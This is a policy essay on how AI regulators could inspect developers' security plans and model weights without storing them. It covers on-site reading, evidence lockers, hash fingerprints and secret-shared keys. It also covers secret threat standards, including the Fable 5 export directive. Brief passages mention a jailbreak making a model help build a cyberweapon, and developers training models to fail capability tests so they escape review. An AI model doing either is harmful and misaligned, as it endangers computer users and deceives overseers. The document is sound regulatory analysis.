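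Weights are harder to leak by accident than documents because they are so large. An inspector can email a 200-page plan by mistake, but not several terabytes of weights. A patient insider can still take a great deal. Harold Martin, a contractor who worked at the NSA and other agencies, pleaded guilty in 2019 after the government found about 50 terabytes of data at his home and in his car, which he had gathered over roughly 20 years. Separately, in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA, and other hackers used one of them in a worldwide attack. The NSA is probably among the agencies best able to protect weights, but it has failed to protect some of its own most sensitive material.

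The risk of a leak would depend heavily on details that S. 5061 omits. The bill doesn't specify whether the NSA would receive a copy of the weights or examine them on the developer's computers. If the agency did take a copy, the bill sets no rules on where to store it, who could use it or when to delete it. The NSA would also have to open a test-bed, a secure environment for trying out unreleased models, to other federal agencies, qualified researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that build those operators' systems. Some of those companies could be large cloud firms that compete with the developer. Test-bed users wouldn't need access to a model's weights, but the bill doesn't explicitly prohibit it.

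The bill also does not exempt the material that developers must hand over for testing from public release, though it does exempt voluntary incident reports and information that companies share through a separate threat-intelligence programme with the NSA. This gap is probably less important than the missing storage rules, because the NSA could rely on FOIA's protection for business secrets and on a 1959 law that shields its activities from disclosure.

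A deletion rule would protect models much better against a brief intrusion than against a long one. If the NSA had a 1% chance of a breach each year and kept each model for only 21 days, the chance of a breach during those days would be about 0.06%. That figure applies only if the intruder takes what is there and leaves. The hackers in the OCC's mailboxes had probably been there for about 21 months when Microsoft noticed them. An intruder who stayed that long at the NSA's testing centre could copy each new model as it came in, however promptly the agency deleted the last one.

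## Checking security without collecting the plans

An intruder can't copy a security plan from a regulator's computers if it was never stored there, even with months of access. If Larkfield kept its 200-page plan on its own premises and let inspectors read it there, the regulator could still learn about the open maintenance connection on page 140. But if Larkfield later claimed that the page had promised a repair by September, not July, the regulator would have no copy to check.

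A regulator can hold less in six main ways, and it can combine them:

| Method | Who reads the sensitive parts | What the regulator keeps | How to settle a later dispute | Leak it prevents | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on the premises | Visiting inspectors | Notes and findings | Inspectors go back and read the plan again | Theft of the plan from the regulator | Inspectors' notes and memories |
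| Resident inspectors | Inspectors who work at the company | Reports and findings | The inspectors describe what they saw | The same | Inspectors who grow too close to the company |
| Company-hosted store | Inspectors, on the company's system | A log of what they opened | The company reopens the file | The same | Any remote connection to the store |
| Independent auditor | The auditor's staff | The auditor's conclusions | The regulator asks for the auditor's papers | The same | The auditor's own computers |
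| Redacted filing | Company staff, and inspectors on request | The plan without its most dangerous passages | The company produces the full text | Theft of those passages | A company that removes too much or too little |
| Short retention | The regulator's staff | Only its decision, after deletion | The company produces its copy | Theft of old plans | Theft of current plans |

### Reading the plan on the company's premises

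Nuclear inspectors have worked under a rule of this kind since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them, under standard terms set out in INFCIRC/153. Each country gives the agency design information about its nuclear plants so that inspectors know how material moves through them and where to put cameras and seals. Some of that information could help a competitor copy the plant.

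Under paragraph 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a country considers some design information particularly sensitive, it can ask the agency to examine it on the country's own premises. The country then doesn't have to send the information to the agency, provided that it remains available there for "ready further examination".

Without the condition about further examination, inspectors would depend on whatever they noted on one visit. But paragraph 8 doesn't explain how an inspector would know that a drawing she sees in year five is the one she saw in year one. IAEA inspectors can partly make up for this by comparing the drawing with the building. Larkfield's inspector could likewise ask a tester to try the maintenance connection, but the test wouldn't show what deadline page 140 gave in January.

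The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would require yearly audits of large AI developers, gives companies a similar option. The auditor could see every unredacted document it reasonably needed, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on company premises and could restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing material.

These restrictions could leave very little evidence. They must serve a purpose such as cybersecurity, but the bill doesn't require them to be proportionate, so Larkfield might ban notes altogether and leave the auditor to assess its internal controls from memory. Larkfield would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it had a frontier model in use, plus five years. The bill doesn't require it to keep the documents the auditor read, so in a dispute about page 140, it's possible that neither side would have the January version.

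The bill is stricter about the licensed verification organisations that would assess the largest developers. Any restrictions a developer places on them must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the organisations must describe in their reports any material limit on what they could see. An AI regulator would do well to apply both conditions to its own inspectors' visits.

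### Inspectors who stay

A visiting inspector sees what the company has prepared, whereas an inspector with a desk at Larkfield would notice that engineers still used the maintenance connection after the company had reported it closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It has traditionally limited each posting to seven years so that inspectors don't start to view the plant as its managers do.

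The nearest parallel in AI is a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If an inspector writes her notes on Larkfield's laptop, they can't leak from her own organisation's computers, but Larkfield may be able to read them. It would be safer for the regulator to supply an offline computer and keep it in a locked cabinet at Larkfield.

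Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A licence would solve the problem of authority, since Larkfield couldn't send a government inspector home and keep its licence. Friendships in a small field would remain a problem, though rotating inspectors would help.

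### Evidence lockers

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces security standards for the power grid, chose a central store with unusual limits. Its *FERC Issues Letter Order Approving Financing for ERO Secure Evidence Locker Development* justifies the cost on the grounds that attackers constantly seek information they could use against the grid.

*Align Registered Entity Training* (2023), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, describes how a utility's authorised staff upload the evidence that auditors need. The auditors analyse it in temporary, isolated environments, and the locker doesn't connect to any other system. They therefore have less reason to keep a utility's files in email, where hackers found the secrets of US banks.

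Before NERC adopted the lockers, it used something closer to the IAEA's rule. Utilities kept evidence about the physical security of their most important substations on their own premises, and auditors came there to read it. According to a 2022 order by FERC, the federal commission that oversees NERC, NERC decided that the lockers made this special treatment unnecessary. NPCC's *2023 CIP ERT Overview and Lessons Learned* (2023), from the regional body for the north-east, still let a utility show auditors the files on its own system, give them a remote login or upload the files to a locker. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) still has a chapter on the lockers' reference numbers.

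NERC stopped leaving some of its most sensitive evidence with the organisations it oversees, which counts against leaving security plans with AI companies. But NERC oversees more than a thousand organisations, and visiting them all is a heavy burden, while an AI regulator might have only a dozen licensees in its highest tier. The FERC order also reports only that NERC was confident in the lockers, and doesn't measure how often either method leaks.

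The benefit of a locker depends on how long files stay in it. If five AI companies each left a plan there for 60 days a year, at different times, it would hold an average of 0.8 plans at a time (5 × 60 ÷ 365). A thief who broke in briefly would find about one plan instead of five, but one who kept access for a year could take all five.

A company-hosted store avoids even that, but a remote login would require Larkfield to open a new connection to its security files while the regulator was pressing it to close an old one. The inspector should probably travel to Larkfield and read the files there.

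### Auditors who report their conclusions

A private auditor could read everything and tell the regulator only that Larkfield complies, apart from one serious weakness that it must repair by July. The regulator would then hold little for a thief to steal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would instead send the government a full report at least every six months. The organisation and the developer would both keep the report and supporting materials for at least five years. Officials could ask to see those materials, which would help settle disputes.

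The retention rule also moves the danger to the organisation that keeps the material, because one with five clients could hold five years of sensitive material about each of them. The bill doesn't specify where the material must be kept, so the government's regulations could require it to be kept in a locked room at each client's site.

Attackers already target auditors. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available AI models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

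#### METR's October review

Readers of an auditor's report have to judge its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version and assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

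Readers of the public version couldn't check conclusions that depended on the removed passages. METR's team relied entirely on the internal report, so they could find gaps in Anthropic's argument more easily than false statements in its evidence. In a review of an earlier report, METR had also interviewed an employee to verify claims and checked that the redactions were justified, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*.

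Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but kept its conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a review harder to trust, because the public might never hear of a review the company had blocked. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that under the newer terms Anthropic has no veto but can still require some redactions.

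METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

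The access still exposed a discrepancy between the public and private versions of the risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Larkfield's auditors should have the same right to disclose redactions, because a company may describe page 140 more favorably in public than in private.

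Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't examine. She is writing about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. Her objection is weaker when an auditor reports that a connection bypasses an alarm, since a second auditor can repeat the test, and stronger when the auditor concludes that Larkfield could keep out a major state.

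### Redacted filings and short retention

Larkfield could file its plan without page 140, the alarm thresholds and the list of jobs with access to the weights. The regulator's staff could study the other pages at their desks, and an inspector could read the missing ones at Larkfield. This would save a good deal of travel, but the remaining pages might still reveal a weakness. If the network diagram shows every connection except one, a careful reader may work out where the gap is. The inspector should compare the full and shortened plans before Larkfield files anything.

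Deleting the plan after approval would prevent a thief from finding many years of plans, as an intruder might have done in the government's chemical security tool. But a federal agency can't choose a deletion date on its own. The National Archives has to approve its schedule, and the agency has to keep documents needed for a lawsuit or a pending FOIA request. If the regulator fined Larkfield, it might have to keep page 140 for years, so it would be better not to collect the page.

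### What the regulator loses

A regulator that doesn't keep the plans loses knowledge more easily when staff leave. If the inspector who read Larkfield's plan resigned, her replacement would have to start again from short findings. Comparing companies would also be harder. If the same supplier had installed maintenance connections at Larkfield and two of its competitors, an analyst with all the plans could find this with one search, but three inspectors who each knew one company might never notice.

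An outside group can do some of this comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. But anyone who compares the companies has to know about all of them, which makes them another attractive target. The same few inspectors could visit every company in the highest tier and record the type of each weakness and the supplier involved, but no network addresses.

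The regulator would also depend on the company to keep letting it in, and losing access can leave permanent gaps in what it knows. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from cameras at its centrifuge workshops. The cameras kept running and Iran stored the recordings, which it promised to hand over if diplomats revived the 2015 nuclear deal. They didn't, and in June 2022 Iran had the cameras removed. The IAEA reported that it had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and couldn't reconstruct what it had missed. A regulator has more power over a company than the IAEA has over a country, since it can suspend the company's licence, but suspension wouldn't recover files the company had deleted.

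A company could also alter the file. Larkfield might change "July" to "September" on page 140 after missing the deadline. Falsifying a document to obstruct a federal agency's investigation is already a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but someone has to notice the change. An employee might, yet ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but a changed date wouldn't be one.

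### How a fingerprint shows that a file has changed

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets the regulator detect this kind of alteration without keeping the page. A common method called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but even a tiny change produces a very different one. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

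There are 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Two files could in theory share one, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make that happen with SHA-256. The regulator could use the method like this:

1. In January an inspector reads page 140 at Larkfield and computes the fingerprint of that exact file with the regulator's own software.
2. The regulator records the 64 characters and the date. Larkfield keeps the page.
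3. In August Larkfield produces what it says is the January page, and the regulator computes the fingerprint again.
4. If the two strings match, the file is the one the inspector read. If they differ, somebody has changed it.

The regulator should record a separate fingerprint for each page, so that Larkfield can later show page 140 to a judge without revealing the other 199. The 200 fingerprints would take up about 13 kilobytes.

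A thief can't work backwards from a fingerprint to a page, but he may be able to guess what the page says. If he knew the wording of a standard form and lacked only the repair date, he could try every date until the fingerprint matched. Larkfield can prevent this by adding a long random number to each page before the inspector computes the fingerprint, and keeping that number with the page. Fingerprinting methods can also become unreliable over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under an older method, SHA-1, so the regulator should record fingerprints under two unrelated methods.

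A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the page was true. Larkfield could write a flattering plan for inspectors and use another one itself. To catch this, the inspector could pick an engineer at random, ask him to open the copy he works from, and compare its fingerprints with those of the official plan. A lost page can't be recovered from its fingerprint, so the regulator also needs a sealed copy. Larkfield could keep one in a safe under the regulator's numbered seal, which would show whether anyone had opened the safe.

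A sealed copy at Larkfield is no use if Larkfield burns down or refuses entry. An independent custodian could therefore hold an encrypted copy, with the key split among Larkfield, the regulator and the custodian so that any two of them can open it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. For example, if the key is 7, a straight line could start at a height of 7 and rise by a random amount, say 3, at each step. The line reaches heights of 10, 13 and 16 at steps one, two and three, and each party gets one of these points. Any two parties can redraw the line and trace it back to 7. A party with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could start at any height. Real systems apply the same idea to very large numbers, using remainders after division by a prime.

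If the regulator and the custodian each had an independent 5% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of both being breached that year would be 0.25%, compared with 5% if the regulator held readable copies. The parties should redraw the line every year, keeping the same key, so that a thief can't combine a number stolen one year with one stolen in a later year.

### An arrangement for Larkfield

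Larkfield's licence could combine these methods as follows:

| Material | Where it stays | Who has access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | Offline computer in a reading room at Larkfield | Two named inspectors and the Larkfield staff who need it | Two years after a new plan replaces it |
| Sealed copy | Safe at Larkfield | An inspector and a Larkfield officer, together | The same |
| Encrypted copy | Independent custodian | Any two of Larkfield, the regulator and the custodian | The same |
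| Page fingerprints | Regulator | Inspectors and enforcement staff | Permanently |
| Findings: type of weakness, severity, deadline, page number | Regulator's isolated network | The two inspectors, their supervisor and enforcement staff on a case | In full until the repair, then without the page number |
| Inspection dates, decisions and fines | Regulator's public register | Anyone | Permanently |

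The two inspectors would visit every three months and could come unannounced. They could take notes, but the notes would stay in a locked cabinet at Larkfield and only the findings would leave. For page 140, the finding might read: "Remote access, severe, repair by 1 July, page 140." If Larkfield later claimed that the deadline was September, an inspector and a Larkfield officer would open the safe and check the page against its fingerprint. If the sealed page was missing or didn't match, they would ask the custodian for the encrypted copy. The licence should treat unexplained tampering as a serious violation in itself. Otherwise, a company would have a reason to destroy a page that was damaging enough.

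This arrangement requires more staff. Six pairs of inspectors could cover a dozen companies at two per pair, and the pairs would need to meet regularly to compare types of weakness. The finding would also still be worth stealing, since a thief who read it would know to look for a remote connection and how long he had to find it, though not where it was.

The regulator should have to telephone Larkfield's head of security within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that an intruder has reached a system containing Larkfield's information. It shouldn't wait for proof that the intruder copied anything, and it shouldn't use email, which the intruder may be reading. Within 72 hours it should send a list of the Larkfield records on that system by courier, followed by weekly updates until the investigation ends. The FBI could ask in writing for a delay of up to three days to avoid alerting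 the intruder, but not if the records described an unfixed weakness. The custodian and any outside auditor should have the same duties.

Suppose the regulator discovers an intruder in its findings system on the morning of 3 March and calls Larkfield that afternoon. Larkfield had planned to keep the maintenance connection until July because replacing it takes six months, but it can unplug the connection that evening and send a technician to the data centre whenever something breaks. Sending technicians is slow and expensive, so Larkfield would be unlikely to do it for four months without a specific warning.

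## Licence requirements and decisions based on secret information

Larkfield can unplug its maintenance connection without knowing who broke into the regulator. A new requirement based on secret information would be harder to deal with. If intelligence about a new kind of attack persuaded the regulator that Larkfield's approved plan was no longer good enough, Larkfield would need to know what to change, and it might want to argue that the regulator was wrong. Outsiders would also like to know whether the new requirement was strict enough, even though the reasons for it were classified.

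### How a secret threat assessment binds a nuclear plant

US nuclear power stations have worked under a partly secret requirement for decades. Each plant must be able to defeat the attacker described in the design basis threat, but the NRC publishes only a general version of that description, in section 73.1 of eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*. It describes attackers who are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They may split into several groups, use vehicle bombs on land or water, and have help from someone inside the plant. The only public description of hacking is the phrase "a cyber attack".

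The public version omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs. The plant's security planners can read those details in protected documents. The details largely determine what the plant has to build, because a fence and guard force that could stop four attackers might fail against twelve.

New intelligence becomes a duty in stages:

1. NRC analysts study what terrorists have done elsewhere and judge which methods they could use against a US plant.
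2. The staff recommend changes to the threat description, and the NRC's commissioners vote on them.
3. The NRC sends the protected details to the plants and sets a deadline.
4. Each plant revises its security plan, and the NRC reviews it.
5. Inspectors stage a mock attack to see whether the plan works.

In April 2003, for example, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. It gave them until October 2004.

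The mock attacks take place at each plant at least once every three years. A team with laser weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor's core, and the guards try to stop them. The plant's operator knows roughly when the team will come but isn't supposed to know the team's plan. If the attackers succeed, the operator has to fix the weakness that let them through.

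An AI regulator could divide its requirement in the same way. The public rule might require Larkfield to stop a foreign intelligence service that has inside help. A protected document might specify that the service has recruited one employee, can exploit two unknown software faults and will keep trying for 18 months. Larkfield could meet part of this requirement by having two people approve any large transfer from its storage system. If the regulator changed "one employee" to "two", that defence would no longer be enough, because both approvers might work for the foreign service. Larkfield would know to add a third approver, but readers of the public rule would see no change.

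### Who influences the secret part

The nuclear industry had an opportunity to influence the 2003 changes, according to a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO found the NRC's process generally logical and its analysts well trained. But the analysts had sent their draft to the industry before finishing it. After the industry objected, the analysts removed some weapons from the list and reduced the size of the vehicle bomb.

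NRC officials said that further analysis of the intelligence explained these changes. GAO didn't disprove this, but it concluded that the process appeared to base the threat on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force should have to face. GAO recommended that the NRC write such criteria and have a different office collect the industry's views.

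A regulator does need to hear from a plant's operators, who know what a new defence would cost and how long it would take. But the cost doesn't affect how many people a foreign intelligence service can recruit. An AI regulator's analysts could finish and date their assessment of the threat before any licensee saw it. If the regulator then decided that defending against two recruited employees was too expensive, an auditor could see that it had accepted a known risk.

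In one of the three mock attacks that GAO watched, a lapse in protecting the attackers' plan may have helped the guards do better. The industry's trade association had hired the attackers from Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's plants. SAFE-AI avoids that conflict of interest by using government testers.

The courts have been able to review the public part of the design basis threat. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise it by regulation and to consider several factors, including attacks from the air. The 2007 rule did not require plants to defend against aircraft, because the NRC considered this a job for the military and the aviation authorities. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and others challenged the omission. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the rule.

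Public Citizen lost, but it could bring the case because the NRC had explained in public why it was leaving aircraft out. It would have had little chance of challenging the NRC for removing a weapon from the secret list. This is a good reason to put broad choices in the public rule. Congress and the public don't need to know how many hackers a major state employs to debate whether AI companies must be able to resist that state.

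### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2026 executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also relies on a secret standard. It concerns what a model can do to other people's computers and sets no requirements for guarding weights. Agencies must create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting other officials.

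A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can volunteer the model for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval requirement for new models.

Nuclear operators can read the protected details of the threat they must defend against, but AI developers have no assurance that they will see the threshold that applies to their models. The threshold is classified, and agencies will share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria, although it normally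 can comment on a federal standard.

#### What the government has done since June

The White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews on 1 August, an official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), and described it to selected companies three days later. It didn't publish the document, although the order doesn't classify it. An official told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" the document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

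People briefed on the framework described some of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Those are sensible precautions against a leak, but outsiders can't check how strict they are.

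Several groups have tried to get the framework published. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices under FOIA on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then wrote to the president asking him to release the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026; ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

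### Has the government created a licence without saying so?

If the reviews are truly voluntary, a developer that can't discover the threshold can ignore it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that developers no longer have that choice. It accepts that no single government action created a licence, but says that several actions together amount to one. The strongest evidence is what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

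#### The directive about Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an order that made the company withdraw them on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it now needs an export licence for something. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

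Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the regulations the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a user's questions counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives its weights or code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but thought a ban on all foreign use would need more justification.

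On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The White House was also urging Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*).

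#### The administration's case

Rozenshtein summarises the government's account of the Anthropic dispute, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that a jailbreak could make Fable help build a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak revealed only minor faults that other public models could also find.

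Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that, unlike a licence application, an "is informed" letter doesn't need review by other departments. But he also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

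That remark supports the Center for American Progress's view more than anything in the order does. A company has a strong reason to volunteer if it believes Kessler. The order's disclaimer doesn't change this, because it means only that the section on model reviews doesn't authorise a licence. It doesn't limit the department's separate powers over exports.

The order in the Anthropic case worked more like a product recall than a licence requirement. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so it wasn't being punished for refusing a review. OpenAI's delay looks more like a licence requirement, since the company waited for the government's agreement before a full release. One delayed product doesn't show that every developer now needs permission, but other developers can't easily tell whether they do while the framework is secret.

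The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to a president having this power without public rules, because he could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened. The libertarian Cato Institute shares some of its concern and considers it a rule-of-law problem that so few facts about the directive are known.

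### The fairness argument

The case against secret requirements and secret evidence has a simple structure:

1. A company can reliably follow a rule only if it knows what the rule requires.
2. A company can properly contest a decision only if it knows the evidence against it.
3. A regulator that keeps both secret therefore leaves a company unable to comply reliably or defend itself.

The first two premises need different remedies, because a regulator can disclose a rule without disclosing the intelligence behind it, or the reverse. The three US examples also differ in how much they hide:

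| | Nuclear design basis threat | Threshold for covered AI models | Directive about Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | A general description of the attacker | The order creating the process | At first, only what Anthropic disclosed; later the letter |
| What the company can read | The protected details | Whatever officials consider appropriate | An order that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific reasons |
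| Formal effect | Binding | None; the review is voluntary | Binding |

#### Knowing the rule

The nuclear system largely satisfies the first premise, since a plant's planners can read the details they must meet. The AI threshold satisfies it only in part. A developer can ask about one model and get an answer, but may not be able to tell from it whether next year's model will qualify. The developer must also show the government an unfinished product in order to ask.

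The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail and avoid a review. That doesn't justify hiding the type of test or the score that triggers a review. The government could also publish 100 practice tasks of similar difficulty. If Larkfield's model solved 55 of them, the company could estimate its score on the secret test to within about ten percentage points. It would then know whether its model was close to the triggering score, though a dishonest developer would also know roughly how badly its model had to perform to avoid a review.

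#### Knowing the evidence

The leading US case on secret evidence against a company is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, decided that the purchase threatened national security, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell, but neither explained why.

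The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the appeals court in Washington ruled that they could review how he had reached it. Ralls already owned the projects, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process applied. The government had to tell Ralls what action it planned to take, show the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but did not have to disclose anything classified. The two sides settled in 2015.

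This would help Larkfield in some disputes and hardly at all in others. Suppose the regulator plans to suspend Larkfield's licence because a supplier has reported that the maintenance connection is still open. The report is unclassified, so Larkfield could read it and show that technicians removed the connection in July. But if the regulator's only evidence is an intercepted message in which a foreign service boasts of recruiting a Larkfield engineer, the regulator could withhold everything that mattered under *Ralls*.

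The case also protects rights a company already has better than those it hopes to gain. Courts have long required a fair procedure before the government takes away a licence, but a company applying for its first would have a weaker claim. An export order would be even harder to challenge, since a judge might not treat the chance to sell a model abroad as property, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review.

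#### Summaries and cleared lawyers

*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012) requires more disclosure than *Ralls*. The Treasury had relied partly on classified evidence to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity that it accused of supporting terrorism. The appeals court for the western states ruled that the department should have given the charity an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence, unless it could show why neither was possible. The court still upheld the freeze because it thought the charity would have lost anyway.

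In the case of the intercepted message, a useful summary might read, "We believe that a foreign service has recruited someone who can reach your weights." Larkfield could respond by showing that nobody acting alone can copy the weights. It would struggle more to answer "We have concerns about your security", which contains no specific allegation. In 2009 Britain's highest court set a helpful minimum when it held that people under anti-terrorist restrictions must be told enough about the allegations against them to give their lawyers effective instructions.

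A cleared lawyer could read the whole message and notice, for instance, that the boast was second-hand. But the lawyer couldn't ask the engineer where he was on the date it mentions without revealing the date. British courts use cleared lawyers called special advocates, who normally can't discuss the case with the person they represent once they have seen the secret evidence. Larkfield's lawyer should therefore question the engineer broadly before reading the message. The lawyer would also need help from someone who understands the storage system. Larkfield's head of security, who already has a clearance, could help.

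The Fable dispute suggests how much it can help for a company to see the evidence behind an order. After Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' report that led to the order, it tested the same tasks on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same software faults, and every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. This is the company's own account, but other developers could check it. Anthropic also built a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so sharing the report helped the government as well.

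An AI regulator would sometimes have to act before any of this could happen. If it learned that someone was about to copy Larkfield's weights, it should be able to suspend the company's licence the same day. The suspension could lapse after ten days unless the regulator had given Larkfield a usable summary and a judge had read the secret evidence. Export controls on Fable lasted 18 days. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, five senators asked the administration what notice, chance to reply and appeal a company would get in future. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

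### What the public can learn

A company that gets a fair hearing in secret may be satisfied with a result that endangers everyone else. For example, Larkfield and the regulator might agree to leave the maintenance connection open for another year, and nobody at the hearing would have a reason to object.

#### Hearings on protected information

The NRC lets outside groups take part in some of its hearings and, in principle, see protected documents. Under the rules in the eCFR, a participant must need the document to raise or argue a specific objection, and must have the knowledge or training to use it. The agency staff or whoever created the document makes the first decision, and the official running the hearing settles disputes. Outside groups can therefore challenge a refusal, but they may struggle to show that they need a document without knowing what it says.

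San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group that opposes California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, asked the NRC to consider a terrorist attack when it reviewed the environmental effects of storing used fuel at the site. The NRC refused, partly because it couldn't discuss such an attack in public. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that secrecy might change the procedure but didn't excuse the agency from doing the analysis.

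The NRC then did the analysis and concluded that an attack wouldn't have a significant environmental effect, but withheld some of the information it had relied on. The group asked for a closed hearing in which its representatives could examine that information. The NRC refused, and in 2011 the same court held that the law didn't require such a hearing, so the group couldn't fully check the analysis.

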